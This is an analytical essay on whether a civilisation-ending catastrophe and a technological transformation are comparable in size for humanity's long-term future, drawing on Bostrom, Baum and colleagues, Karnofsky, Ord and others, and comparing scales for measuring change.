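# Whether a civilisation-ending catastrophe and a technological transformation are comparable in size for the long-term future

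## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

A small literature in philosophy, risk analysis and futures studies concerns the long-term future of humanity, meaning what may become of civilisation over thousands, millions or even billions of years. Demographers and economists rarely project beyond the coming decades. Writers on the longer span disagree about a great deal, but several predict that civilisation will neither stay much as it is nor just become somewhat richer. They expect science and technology, if they keep developing, to change human life beyond recognition in time. If something stops that development everywhere, it will probably be a disaster large enough to change human life as well.

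Calling a civilisation-ending catastrophe and a technological transformation comparable in size is a different and stronger claim, and it needs much more evidence.

### The argument in premises

The reasoning behind the negative prediction runs as follows.

1. Scientific and technological development either continues or stops.
2. If it continues for long enough, it transforms human life.
3. If it stops, a severe catastrophe stopped it.
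4. A catastrophe severe enough to stop it is itself a large break from present conditions.
5. So large change comes either way.

Several terms in the claim have broad meanings. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts as technology all the useful information that people pass on culturally, including language and double-entry bookkeeping as well as tractors. "Stops" means that development effectively ends everywhere, so science has not stopped if one country abandons research and others carry on. The people whose lives change need not be *Homo sapiens*. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) uses "human civilization" for any civilisation that traces back to the present population, including one run by engineered successors. A civilisation's long-term trajectory is the path it takes over the entire period in which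 it could continue to exist.

Premise 1 is a truism only if "stops" means "stops before it has transformed human life". Science could also keep slowing down, each century adding less than the last, and approach a ceiling not far above the present level. Or it could stop and start again. A loose reading of premise 1 leaves these cases out, while a strict reading includes them but commits premise 3 to the strong claim that every such slowdown is due to a catastrophe.

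The argument also relies on an unstated premise, that a transformation of human life is a large break from present conditions. This is true by definition. With this premise added, the argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

Few people would be certain of premises 2 to 4, so it helps to restate the conclusion as a probability. Large change could fail to happen in three ways: science continues but transforms nothing, science stops without a catastrophe and leaves life much as it was, or a catastrophe stops science and makes only a modest difference to how people live. The probability of large change is one minus the sum of the probabilities of these three outcomes. An objector therefore has to show that one of them is likely, not just conceivable.

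### Three claims of increasing strength

The conclusion in line 5 is the weakest of three claims that a reader might take from the argument. If *s* is the smallest change that counts as large, the premises imply that the transformation and the catastrophe are each at least *s*. They do not limit the ratio between the two, so one could be a thousand times as large as the other and every premise could still be true.

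A stronger claim is that the catastrophe and the transformation are similar in size, so that the ratio between them is near one. This assumes that both can be measured on a single scale. The assumption is easy to miss because "comparable" can mean either that two things fit on one scale or that they lie close together on it. Baum and colleagues draw catastrophes and transformations on the same diagrams, with one curve falling and the other rising, but they deliberately leave the vertical axis unlabelled because people may reasonably measure the size of a civilisation in different ways. The diagrams therefore show direction and rough shape, but they can't be used to calculate a ratio.

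A still stronger claim is that the two changes matter equally. Changes of the same size can differ in importance, as a deposit and a withdrawal of the same sum do to an account holder. Judging importance requires a theory of value, and Baum and colleagues list several conflicting ones. Some are based on the total quality of life of everyone who ever lives, others on the average or on the worst off, and others on humanity's survival regardless of its numbers. Importance also depends on how good a surviving civilisation would be. In *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) distinguishes avoiding near-term catastrophe from improving the futures that follow survival. He argues that the latter might even deserve priority, because a civilisation can survive and still fall far short of what was possible. If he is right, "a transformation" has no fixed importance to compare with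 that of a catastrophe.

### Grades of catastrophe

Premises 3 and 4 both refer to a severe catastrophe, and "catastrophe" covers a wide range of events. A global catastrophe does severe damage worldwide, whether or not people recover from it. Bostrom gives two examples. One is an all-out nuclear war between Russia and the United States, which he thinks is unlikely to cause human extinction. The other is a pandemic that kills everyone it infects, perhaps 95% of humanity or more, while a few groups survive in quarantine.

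The mildest grade is a recoverable disaster, in which advanced civilisation persists somewhere and the survivors restore what they lost. In a collapse, which is worse, advanced civilisation disappears worldwide but some people survive. Bostrom points out that every collapse in the historical record was local, and other advanced societies remained to take over. Baum and colleagues grade collapses by whether the survivors lose only industry or farming as well. Societies have farmed without industry before, but industry needs the food surplus that farming provides, so a catastrophe that destroys agriculture would probably destroy industry too.

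Whether survivors rebuild matters as much as how severe the collapse is. Bostrom considers even a global collapse a potentially recoverable setback if survivors eventually rebuild, "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". If they never do, he calls it an unrecovered collapse and classes it as an existential disaster. The last grade is extinction, which Bostrom counts as a catastrophe only when a species dies out without successors. If a civilisation's members change into a new kind of being, he treats that as a transformation.

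The worst catastrophes are called existential catastrophes, meaning either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. This definition can create a problem for the argument. Suppose technological growth ended permanently at about today's level, but nobody was hurt and daily life went on as before. One could call that an existential catastrophe, since humanity would lose nearly everything it might have become. Premise 3 would then be true by definition, because any permanent halt would count as a catastrophe. But premise 4 would be false in this case, because present conditions would continue. The argument works only if "catastrophe" means damage to how people live in both premises.

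### Transformative change and the posthuman condition

In Premise 2, a technological change counts as transformative if it changes living conditions at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Bostrom sets a similar standard in his shorter chapter, also called *The Future of Humanity*, where he asks which foreseeable developments would alter the human condition at least as profoundly as language, agriculture and industry did.

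In the longer paper he uses a higher bar. He calls the range of technological and economic levels below it the human condition, and what lies above it the posthuman condition. A civilisation is posthuman, in Bostrom's sense, if at least one of these holds:

- its population exceeds one trillion;
- life expectancy exceeds 500 years;
- a large fraction of people have cognitive capacities more than two standard deviations above the present human maximum;
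- most people have near-complete control over their sensory input most of the time;
- psychological suffering has become rare;
- some other change has occurred that is of comparable magnitude or profundity.

He concedes that the list is vague and arbitrary, but its figures give an idea of the distance from the present. One trillion people is about 150 times the 6.6 billion alive when he wrote, and 500 years is about 7.5 times the world life expectancy of 67 that he cites. Nothing on the list requires anyone to alter human biology, so a trillion unmodified people would qualify.

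The last item relies on a judgement of comparable magnitude but offers no method for making it. A collapse still would not qualify, because Bostrom defines the posthuman condition as a level of technological or economic development, and a civilisation that has lost its industry has not reached a higher level.

The gap between the two thresholds matters for premise 2. A second Industrial Revolution would count as transformative but might meet none of the conditions on Bostrom's list. A defender of the five-step argument therefore needs evidence only that continued science will probably bring another change on the scale of industrialisation, which is a weaker claim than that it will bring posthumanity.

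### Two classifications of the future

Bostrom sorts humanity's possible futures into four families: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. In recurrent collapse, civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers without dying out or reaching a higher level. A plateau is a lasting end to technological growth, either at the present level or at a higher level short of the posthuman condition. Posthumanity may arrive through slow growth or a short period of extremely rapid development.

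Extinction belongs on the catastrophe branch of the argument, and posthumanity belongs on the branch where science continues. Recurrent collapse fits neither branch well, because science stops repeatedly but never permanently. A plateau need not involve a catastrophe, so it is the family of scenarios that premise 3 has to exclude.

Bostrom's diagrams plot technological development against time and mark the human condition as a horizontal band, with a pre-human condition below it and the posthuman condition above. Under recurrent collapse, development rises and falls within the human band, however deep each fall, whereas reaching posthumanity means leaving it. On this picture, a collapse and a transformation are not similar in size, and extinction is the only catastrophe that also takes humanity out of the band. Bostrom says the graphs are schematic, so they are weak evidence about magnitudes,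 but they do show that one can accept his account of the future and reject the claim of similar size.

Baum and colleagues, a group of fourteen writers from several disciplines, also use four classes, but they divide the ground differently:

| Class | Definition |
|---|---|
| Status quo trajectory | Civilisation persists in a state broadly similar to its current one, with no radical change in that state or its underlying trends |
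| Catastrophe trajectory | One or more events cause significant harm to civilisation |
| Technological transformation trajectory | Radical breakthroughs put civilisation on a fundamentally different course |
| Astronomical trajectory | Civilisation expands beyond its home planet into the accessible parts of the cosmos |

This classification puts extinction and collapse in one class and expansion into space in its own. The status quo class is the hardest to define, as Baum and colleagues acknowledge. Continuity might refer to the state of civilisation, its rate of change, or the rate at which that rate changes. Steady growth of a few percent a year is continuous by the second standard but, over enough centuries, far from continuous by the first. They settle for defining the status quo as a world whose important features a present-day observer would still broadly recognise.

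They also allow a single scenario to belong to several classes. A technological breakthrough may lead to expansion into space, or to catastrophe if, for instance, someone uses it to engineer a deadly pathogen. A civilisation that has collapsed may rebuild and go on to transform itself. The five-step argument still holds despite this overlap, because "either way" can include cases where both happen. The overlap makes it harder to compare sizes, though. If the same breakthrough is both the transformation and the catastrophe, there are not two separate changes to compare, and if one follows the other, the comparison requires deciding where the first ends.

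### Who has made the argument

None of these authors sets out the five steps as a single argument, though several come close. Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture is a conditional claim about what people will eventually achieve if research does not effectively cease. It supports premise 2, but he adds that one may accept it and still expect research to cease. His shorter chapter comes nearer. He writes that if humanity avoids existential catastrophe, it would be "myopic" to assume that technology will never transform human nature. This amounts to a judgement that either catastrophe or transformation will probably happen. Baum and colleagues reach the same disjunction, writing that civilisation is likely "to either die out or transform". Part of their reason is that the warming Sun will eventually make Earth uninhabitable, which is unrelated to what might halt science.

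In a series of essays on why the present period is unusual, Holden Karnofsky denies that economic growth can continue for long at its current pace. In *This Can't Go On*, he says growth may instead stagnate, explode or collapse, and he leaves room for "something else". Growth could stagnate without a disaster if people ran out of new insights and resources. He does not think this is the most likely outcome, but counting it as possible conflicts with premise 3, at least if growth ends before technology has transformed human life. Another essay in the series, *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* (Karnofsky 2021), has a conclusion that sounds like line 5, but it concerns how special our own time would have to be on any view of the future, not how far conditions will change.

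The closest match in structure is a 2016 talk about one technology, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, by the neuroscientist and philosopher Sam Harris. He asks his audience to imagine two outcomes, one in which people stop improving intelligent machines for good and one in which they continue. He says that only something that destroyed civilisation as we know it could bring about the first, and he calls such an event, "almost by definition", the worst in human history. This covers premises 1, 3 and 4 for machine intelligence. His support for premise 3 is thin. He argues that intelligence is too valuable for people to stop improving it voluntarily, and he dismisses a deliberate halt by saying there is "no brake to pull". He does not claim that the two outcomes are equally large.

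### Where the objections apply

One objection to premise 1 is that development can pause and resume, or slow without ever ending. A critic of premise 2 can argue that the technologies are too difficult to develop, or that people will acquire them and decline to use them. Bostrom notes that having a capability does not imply using it. The main objection to premise 3 is the plateau, which could result from exhausted ideas, a worldwide decision to give up research, or a political order stable enough to freeze development.

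A temporary collapse poses a problem for Premise 4. If survivors rebuilt within a few centuries, the collapse would be terrible for those who lived through it but might have little effect on the course of a civilisation that lasts a million years.

A critic can also accept all the premises and object to the inferences drawn from them. The critic might argue that the two changes differ in magnitude on most measures, or that only one is permanent. Either point counts against inferring that the changes are similar in size because both are large. The critic might also argue that one is a loss and the other may be a gain, which counts against the further inference that they are equally important.

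## Why might every long future differ greatly from the present?

### The Technological Completion Conjecture

The best-known support for premise 2, that science transforms human life if it continues for long enough, is Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture. Bostrom conjectures that unless efforts to develop science and technology effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that technology could give them within physical laws and material constraints. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, a short reference entry, omits "important" and "basic" and extends the claim to every technological capability that physics allows. Bostrom's version is safer because it could still be true if many trivial inventions were never made.

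He illustrates the idea with a large but finite box. The space inside represents capabilities, and sand poured into it represents research effort. Where people pour determines which piles rise first, but if they keep pouring, they fill the whole box. On this view, research funding affects the order and dates of inventions but not which ones are eventually made. A neglected technology arrives late, either by an indirect route or because general progress has made it so easy that it takes very little effort.

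Bostrom names two ways in which the conjecture could be false. Some capability that physics permits might be so hard to obtain that even an indefinitely long effort would never reach it. Or people might never develop some technology that they could have developed, even though research in general continues indefinitely. A permanent worldwide taboo on one line of research might have that effect.

The box also fills only if the flow of sand doesn't shrink too fast. Suppose one century's research fills a quarter of the box, and each later century adds half as much as the one before. The box never gets more than half full, even though research never stops. A defender could reply that development has "effectively" ceased in this case, so the conjecture doesn't apply. That reply saves the conjecture but makes it less informative, because almost any disappointing future could then count as one in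 which development effectively ceased.

Even if true, the conjecture only concerns what people will be able to do. Premise 2 also requires that some of the possible technologies be transformative and that people use at least one of them. To argue that such technologies are feasible, Bostrom relies on what the engineer Eric Drexler calls theoretical applied science, which uses simulation and known physical laws to study systems that nobody can yet build. One of his examples is control of ageing. Someone who kept a 20-year-old's yearly risk of death would have a life expectancy of about a thousand years, twice the figure on Bostrom's list of posthuman conditions. To stay below the posthuman threshold, a civilisation would have to fail to reach or choose to forgo every condition on that list.

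Bostrom asks doubters whether they think such technologies are infeasible or merely distant. If merely distant, will people still lack them in 200 years, or in 10,000? This is a good reply to the objection that many difficult steps remain, provided each is feasible. It is weaker against the view that people will choose to stop developing them.

### Staying within the human condition

Bostrom claims more generally that the longer the period considered, the less likely technological civilisation is to remain within the human condition throughout. He redraws his diagrams on an expanded scale, where the human condition becomes a thin strip and a line that stays inside it indefinitely starts to look peculiar. This is only suggestive, since he chose the scale. The underlying argument is that even a small chance of leaving the human condition adds up over time if it recurs.

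Because of the word "throughout", Bostrom's claim is about whether a large change happens at some point, not whether conditions at any particular late date will be unfamiliar. The probability that civilisation has gone extinct or become posthuman by a given date can only rise as the date moves later. Extinction is permanent, but Bostrom allows that a posthuman civilisation might later fall back into the human condition. People a million years from now could therefore live roughly as people do today, even if civilisation had been posthuman in between.

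### The chance of cycling for ever

For recurrent collapse, the argument comes down to a calculation. Let *p* be the chance that a cycle ends in extinction or in a breakthrough to the posthuman condition. Civilisation is still cycling after *n* cycles only if neither has happened in any of them, so the probability of this is

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ),

where each *p* is the chance for that cycle, given that civilisation was still cycling when it began. Bostrom gives no figures, but a few illustrative ones show how much depends on the way *p* behaves.

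| Chance of leaving the cycle | Still cycling after 100 cycles | Still cycling after 1 million cycles | Limit as cycles continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% every time | 0.6% | practically 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% every time | 90% | practically 0 | 0 |
| 5% divided by the number of the cycle | 77% | 49% | 0 |
| 5% at first, then halving each cycle | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Bostrom concludes that the pattern will end with probability one unless the chance of a breakout "converges to zero at a sufficiently rapid rate". If *p* is the chance of a breakout in each cycle, the chance of cycling for ever is zero when the sum of the *p*'s grows without limit. When *p* starts at 5% and halves each time, the *p*'s add up to only 10%, so civilisation has about a 90% chance of cycling for ever.

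The probability reaches one only over infinitely many cycles, though, and Earth allows only a finite number. If a cycle takes a thousand years, a million cycles take a billion years, which is roughly as long as the planet may remain habitable. If *p* is 5%/*n* in the *n*th cycle, Bostrom's condition holds, yet civilisation would still have about an even chance of cycling after those million cycles. In practice, his conclusion therefore needs *p* to stay high enough for long enough, which is a stronger requirement than the one he states.

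He has an independent reason to think the cycle of collapse and recovery will end. An endless cycle would need a cause of collapse that affects every advanced civilisation, that no civilisation can learn to counteract, and that never kills everyone. He calls this a "carefully calibrated homeostatic mechanism" and doubts that one exists.

*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) simulates ten futures over 1,000 years. In each year of normal activity, technological capacity rises and the stock of resources falls, each by a fixed amount. When the stock runs out or a random hazard strikes, civilisation collapses and loses part of its technology. After a dormant period, it restarts with a fraction of its original resources. Civilisation is technologically active for 38% to 100% of the time, depending on the scenario.

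In the cyclical "Ouroboros" scenario, civilisation keeps 60% of its technology at each collapse, lies dormant for 70 years and recovers 35% of its original resources. With the baseline parameters, the first collapse comes after about 615 years and the second about 285 years later. If the same rules continued beyond the simulated millennium, technology would settle into a permanent cycle between about 48% and 81% of its starting level.

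These rules include no extinction or breakthrough, and every recovery restores the same 35%, so the cycle can't end and *p* is zero by assumption. Blanco and colleagues say they assumed their collapse and recovery values rather than observing them, so the model can't show how likely endless cycling is. But they find that outcomes depend most on how fast people deplete resources and how much they recover after a collapse. People could change both, which supports Bostrom's doubt that the pattern would go on indefinitely.

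Depletion could also reduce *p*. Baum and colleagues tentatively expect successive civilisations to be smaller, mainly because earlier ones will have burned the accessible fossil fuels. A smaller civilisation might be less able to reach the posthuman condition or to build anything that could kill everyone. But if each peak is lower than the last, the cycle drifts away from present conditions, and survivors may end up farming without industry. The cycle would then continue within the human condition, but at a level far below today's.

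Two further qualifications weaken the calculation. Bostrom says a cycle could also end in a stable, sustainable civilisation, which might remain within the human condition. Nobody knows *p* either, and anyone who gives a 10% probability to a mechanism that never fails must give at least 10% to endless cycling.

### Karnofsky's "conservative" and "skeptical" views

Karnofsky argues that a delay of thousands of years before radical change would make little difference in the long run. He thinks advanced AI could cause an explosion in productivity this century, after which people or their digital descendants could begin to settle the galaxy. On what he calls the "conservative" view, galactic settlement is possible but far off. He first imagines a delay of 500 years, then extends it to 100,000, with many civilisations rising and falling in the meantime.

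On Karnofsky's timeline of the galaxy, even the longer delay of 100,000 years takes up less than a pixel. If a chart 1,500 pixels wide covered 15 billion years, each pixel would represent ten million years, so 100,000 years would fill a hundredth of a pixel. He concludes that his view and the conservative one are the same in the scheme of things.

This is a fair reply to anyone who infers from slow progress that the far future will resemble the present. It gives no reason to think that settlement will happen, because the conservative view already assumes it. The result also depends on the choice of scale, since all of recorded history would fit inside the same pixel, and most people would agree that important things have happened in that time.

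On the "skeptical" view, humans and their descendants never spread through the galaxy. Karnofsky lists many possible reasons. Long-distance settlement might be impossible, nobody might want it, or opponents might block it. Settlements might fail to last for billions of years. Humanity might destroy itself first, or an extraterrestrial species might get in the way. He puts the combined probability of these reasons, including any he hasn't thought of, at more than 50%, though he would find it strange to call them overwhelmingly likely.

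Settling the galaxy is much harder than transforming human life, so that estimate does not imply that the future will probably stay ordinary. Even if interstellar travel proved impossible, people could still live for 500 years on Earth. If humanity destroyed itself, that would also be a large change. Only a future with neither a catastrophe nor a transformation would count against the five-step argument, and Karnofsky gives no separate probability for it.

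### Why present growth cannot continue

The most ordinary forecast is that the world economy will keep growing by a few percent a year. Karnofsky calculates in *This Can't Go On* that at 2% a year the economy doubles about every 35 years, and after 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could leave it in that time without travelling faster than light, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's.

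The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes an earlier version of this calculation by the economist Robin Hanson. He assumed a doubling every fifteen years, which gives growth by a factor of 10²⁰⁰ over ten thousand years.

Energy use would reach its limits sooner. The blog Do the Math (2011) assumes growth of 2.3% a year, or roughly tenfold each century. It estimates that solar panels covering all the world's land at 20% efficiency would supply about 600 times the energy people then used. At that growth rate, energy use would reach this level in under 300 years. Karnofsky extends the blog's figures and finds that energy use would match the combined output of all the stars in the galaxy within about 2,500 years.

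One objection is that economic value could grow without a proportional increase in the use of matter or energy. People might pay more for better music, medicine or experiences made from the same atoms. In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky accepts that this is conceivable and asks how good those experiences would have to be. He supposes that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as a year of today's world output, and that every atom in the galaxy is a person enjoying a whole year of such seconds. At 2% growth, the economy would reach that value in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky gives 9,150 years, but he counts ten times too many seconds in a year, which adds about a century.) For growth to continue another 1,200 years, each of those lives would have to become about 20 billion times better still.

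Karnofsky says this is not a mathematical proof that such growth is impossible. He adds that nobody has a good reason to expect a trend only a couple of centuries old to last another ten thousand years. That seems right, and the conclusion holds even if his estimate of the limit is wrong by many orders of magnitude. At 2% growth a year, an error of a factor of a billion changes the date when growth would reach the limit by only about a thousand years.

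The calculation rules out a constant rate of growth over ten thousand years, but not a constant level of wealth. Growth could fade away and leave a world somewhat richer than today's. That world would stay close to the present one only if growth faded quite soon, because growth of two percent a year multiplies the economy by 100 in about 233 years and by 1,000 in about 350. Both the end of growth and a few more centuries of it would therefore differ from what we are used to, though if growth simply ended, daily life might change very little.

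### The status quo on astronomical timescales

Baum and colleagues conclude that a status quo trajectory is unlikely to persist, for several reasons that operate on very different timescales. The slowest and most certain is the warming of the Sun, which will make Earth uninhabitable in a few hundred million to a few billion years and end any civilisation that has not moved elsewhere. They doubt that the present kind of civilisation would last that long anyway, given how often major extinction events have occurred in Earth's history.

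Settlements around other stars could outlive Earth, but they too face limits. Baum and colleagues cite estimates that all stars will stop shining in about 10¹⁴ years and that proton decay will end matter in its current form in about 10³⁶ years. A civilisation that had survived until then by spreading through space would have left the status quo long before.

The climate may force civilisation to change before the Sun does. Over the past million years, warm periods have lasted about 15,000 years and occurred about every 100,000. Farming arose in the present warm period, whose mild and stable climate may have been a precondition for it. Climate models suggest that greenhouse gas emissions will prolong this period by about 30,000 to 500,000 years. Baum and colleagues discuss these figures in relation to survivors who have to redevelop agriculture, but any civilisation that still depended on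 open fields would eventually face another glacial period. An industrial civilisation might well adapt, so the climate is a weaker constraint than the Sun.

Their other reasons come from human history. Agriculture and industrialisation brought major changes, and rapid technological and social change suggests to them that another major transformation is likely relatively soon. They acknowledge that civilisation may be more resilient than they think, and that radical technology and space travel may prove elusive. But they reply that people living within the status quo are at least as likely to overestimate its durability. This is a reason for caution about both judgements, but it doesn't show which is more likely to be correct.

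### "Eventually" and slow drift

The astronomical evidence comes close to guaranteeing that present conditions will end, but only on a timescale that makes the claim weak. If civilisation carried on much as it is for 300 million years and then died out as the Sun warmed, it would still have "eventually" died out or transformed, but most people would say it had stayed the same for a very long time. The recurrent-collapse calculation has a similar limitation. If each cycle of collapse and recovery lasted a thousand years and had a 5% chance of being the last, civilisation would still have about a 60% chance of being in the cycle after ten thousand years. If the chance were 0.1% per cycle, that probability would take about 4.6 million years to fall to 1%.

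The claim becomes weaker still if slow drift counts as large change. Baum and colleagues expect genetic drift to turn humanity's descendants into a different species over long enough periods, even without new technology or disaster. Ordinary growth also adds up to large change over time. They say it is a matter of interpretation whether the result still counts as the status quo, and whether today's civilisation is a continuation of the one that existed 1,000 or even 30 years ago.

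If the standard for a great difference is low enough, every long future meets it, because languages, customs and bodies always change. The claim is then close to trivial. It would be true even of a world where science had stopped peacefully, so it could not support the idea that large change comes from either catastrophe or continued science. Bostrom's list and the comparison with the Industrial Revolution avoid this problem by setting a threshold for change, but neither sets a time period.

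The claim that every long future will differ greatly from the present is falsifiable only if it specifies a threshold and a date. For example, it could predict that within the next 10,000 years, living conditions will at some point differ from today's by at least as much as industrialisation changed them. Past transformations are only a rough guide to how likely this is. There have been two in about 10,000 years, agriculture and industry. If such changes come at random at a constant average rate, the chance of at least one more upward transformation in the next 10,000 years is about 86%. The chance falls to about 10% if the same two changes are counted over the roughly 200,000 years that Bostrom says humans have existed. The faster pace of recent history is a reason to prefer the shorter period, but with only two events, the estimate depends heavily on when the count starts.

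## How can the size of a change be measured?

A threshold such as the Industrial Revolution is enough to decide whether a change counts as large, but not whether two large changes are comparable in size. That comparison requires a scale, and even which of the two changes is bigger depends on which reasonable scale is chosen.

### Four scales

Suppose a quantity, such as income per person, is *x* before a change and *y* afterwards. The size of the change, ignoring its direction, could be any of the following.

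- Difference in level: |y − x|.
- Proportional distance: |ln(y/x)|, where ln is the natural logarithm.
- Difference summed over time: |∫ (v\*(t) − v(t)) dt|, where v(t) is the level at each time if the change doesn't happen and v\*(t) is the level if it does.
- Difference in welfare: |u(y) − u(x)|, where u converts a level into how well off people are at that level.

Suppose income per person is 100. A collapse cuts it to 5, and a transformation raises it to 2,000. For the sum over time, assume each change lasts 100 years and income would otherwise have stayed at 100. For welfare, assume u is −1/income, so an extra unit of income is worth less to richer people.

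| Scale | Fall from 100 to 5 | Rise from 100 to 2,000 | Rise divided by fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in level | 95 | 1,900 | 20 |
| Proportional distance | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1 |
| Difference summed over time | 9,500 | 190,000 | 20 |
| Difference in welfare | 0.19 | 0.0095 | 1/20 |

The rise is therefore 20 times as large as the fall, equally large, or a twentieth as large, depending on the measure. Ordinary percentages don't settle which measure to use. They give a fall of 95% and a rise of 1,900%, again a ratio of 20, because both calculations divide by the same starting level.

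### The case for proportional distance

Percentages also give a collapse and the recovery from it different sizes. Income that has fallen by 95% must rise by 1,900% to recover. *How Should Relative Changes Be Measured?* (Tornqvist, Vartia and Vartia, 1980) shows that the logarithm of the ratio of the new value to the old is the only measure of relative change that gives a change and its reversal the same size, lets successive changes add up, and agrees with ordinary percentages when changes are small.

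On this scale, rebuilding from 5 to 100 is as far as going from 100 to 2,000. At 2% growth a year, either would take about 151 years. Where growth compounds, proportional distance measures how much growth a collapse undoes and how much more a transformation requires, which is a good reason to use it for economic output.

The proof doesn't show that proportional distance is the right scale for comparing a collapse with a transformation, though. Tornqvist and colleagues assume from the start that a change must have the same size whatever the units, and they say little about why anyone should prefer relative to absolute differences. Brauen, Erpf and Wasem (2020), in *On Absolute and Relative Change*, weaken that assumption. They require only that the ratio between two changes doesn't depend on the units, which is all that a comparison within one quantity needs. A whole family of measures then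 qualifies:

F(x, y) = (y^(1−λ) − x^(1−λ)) / (1 − λ), or ln(y/x) when λ = 1.

Every measure in the family gives a change and its reversal the same size and lets successive changes add up. Setting λ to 0 gives the difference in level, and setting it to 2 gives the difference in welfare from the example. For the incomes above, the rise divided by the fall is 20^(1−λ), so the comparison depends only on λ. At λ = ½, which Brauen and colleagues suggest as a midpoint between absolute and relative change, the rise is about 4.5 times the fall. They say the right choice depends heavily on context.

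Most people have some intuitions about λ for welfare. In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, Luke Muehlhauser observes that a gift of $500 does more for someone living on $2 a day than for someone living on $50,000 a year. Few would disagree, but how much more is less obvious. The poorer person gains about 52 times as much if λ = 1, and about 2,800 times as much if λ = 2. Anyone who finds 2,800 excessive should also doubt that the fall in the example is 20 times the rise.

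### Where losses stop

Much of the difference between the scales comes from how they treat zero. Income can't fall below zero, so the largest possible loss from 100 is 100, while a gain can be many times that. Any gain that more than doubles income is therefore larger than any possible loss. A transformation that multiplies income by 20 changes its level by more than any catastrophe could, including extinction.

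If welfare is −1/income, it can fall without limit but cannot rise above zero. For a person with an income of 100, no increase in income can raise welfare by more than 0.01, and a fall in income to 50 lowers welfare by the same amount. On this measure, halving everyone's income is therefore as large a change as making everyone infinitely rich.

On a logarithmic scale, neither losses nor gains have a limit. Extinction is an infinitely large change, because the logarithm of a ratio falls without limit as the ratio approaches zero. Baum and colleagues note that population, production and quality of life would all go to zero after extinction, except possibly production, if machines kept running without anyone to maintain them. Extinction would then be a larger change than any transformation. Oddly, though, reducing eight billion people to one is a change of about 23 in natural logarithms, and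 the last death adds an infinite amount.

One way to avoid the infinity is to divide the difference by the larger of the two levels. Tornqvist and colleagues list this among the possible relative measures. The collapse and the transformation then both have size 0.95, and extinction has size 1. Extinction is still larger than any transformation, because no finite gain reaches 1, but it is now barely larger than the collapse. However, the sizes of successive changes no longer add up to the size of the overall change.

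Some quantities, such as quality of life, can fall below zero. Baum and colleagues point out that quality of life is negative when someone would rather be unconscious than have the experience they are having. They think the total for people alive today is clearly positive, but that transformative technology could make it negative, for example through mass enslavement. A loss could then be as large as any gain in level, and the logarithm of the total would be undefined.

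Some quantities have a ceiling as well. Muehlhauser uses the share of people living in extreme poverty as one of his measures. If 90% of people are free of extreme poverty, the share who are free of it can fall by 90 points but rise by only ten. Income and population must also have some upper limit for a civilisation that never leaves Earth, though Baum and colleagues expect that limit to be far above current levels.

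### Adding up the years

The sum over time comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. He represents humanity's trajectory as a curve showing how much value there is at each moment. The area under the curve is the total value of the future, and the size of a change is the area between the old curve and the new one. This works only if value belongs to particular times and can meaningfully be added up. The table simplifies further by treating income as value.

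On this scale, a long duration can compensate for a small difference in level. A collapse to 5 that lasts 2,000 years is as large as a transformation to 2,000 that lasts 100 years.

The size of a change also depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose humanity has 1,000 years left. If income would have stayed at 100 a year, extinction today eliminates 100,000 in total income. A transformation that begins in a century and lasts until the end adds 1,710,000, about 17 times as much. But if that transformation was coming anyway, extinction today eliminates 1,810,000, slightly more than the transformation adds, because the loss includes everything people would have gained later as well as what they have now.

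The same reasoning can make a transformation look small. Ord notes that farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, so whoever started it in one place may only have made it happen sooner. If the transformation in the example would otherwise have come a century later, the breakthrough behind it adds 190,000 rather than 1,710,000.

Ord gives every year equal weight. With a discount rate of 2% a year, a loss a century from now would count for about 14% of the same loss today, and most of the loss from extinction in this example would disappear.

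### Choosing what to measure

The example so far has used income, but other quantities could be chosen, just as other scales could. Baum and colleagues leave the vertical axis of their diagrams unlabelled, so the curves represent some unspecified measure of civilisation's total size. They warn that curves for averages or for inequality might look different. They also doubt that today's measures will still make sense in the distant future, because production and security may take unfamiliar forms. Even population counts may not apply if something other than *Homo sapiens* runs the civilisation.

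This difficulty affects transformations more than collapses. Survivors of a collapse would still be people whose lifespans and harvests someone could measure. But a mind running on a computer might experience thousands of years within a few calendar years, and it isn't clear what its life expectancy would be.

The size of a change also depends on which familiar quantity is measured. Bostrom's posthuman population of a trillion is a proportional distance of 5.0 from the number of people alive when he wrote, while the pandemic he describes, which kills 95% of people, is a distance of 3.0. A rise in life expectancy from 67 to 500 years is a distance of 2.0, and a fall from 67 to about 30, roughly the pre-industrial level, is a distance of 0.8. So even if a collapse and a transformation were equally large when measured by income, the transformation could be larger when measured by either population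 or lifespan.

Ethical views affect which quantity people choose. Suppose a pandemic kills 95% of humanity but the survivors live as well as before. Total quality of life falls by a factor of 20, while the average stays the same. For someone who values only humanity's survival, neither this pandemic nor a twentyfold rise in income changes what matters, and only extinction is a large change. Baum and colleagues add that some ethical theories also count animals. People slaughtered an estimated 68 billion animals for food in 2012, so under those theories the end of industrial farming might be the largest effect of a collapse.

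Judgements of size are therefore hard to separate from judgements of importance. A researcher can compare two changes in energy use without an ethical theory, but needs some view of what matters to justify measuring energy use rather than suffering.

The choice of measure also depends on which data exist. Muehlhauser wanted to include subjective and social well-being in his comparison of life before and after the Industrial Revolution, but he found no usable long-run measures of either. He settled on a score for war-making capacity as his measure of technology, reasoning that a society able to fly bombs across the world can also fly people and goods there. The score is a sensible proxy for power but an odd measure of well-being, because a higher score also means a greater ability to cause a catastrophe.

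### Return and novelty

Ord also mentions the option of using many quantities at once. Humanity's situation is then a point in a space whose dimensions might include technological capacity, coordination and wisdom, and its history is a path through that space. The path could show whether humanity has been near a given point before, which none of the four scales can show.

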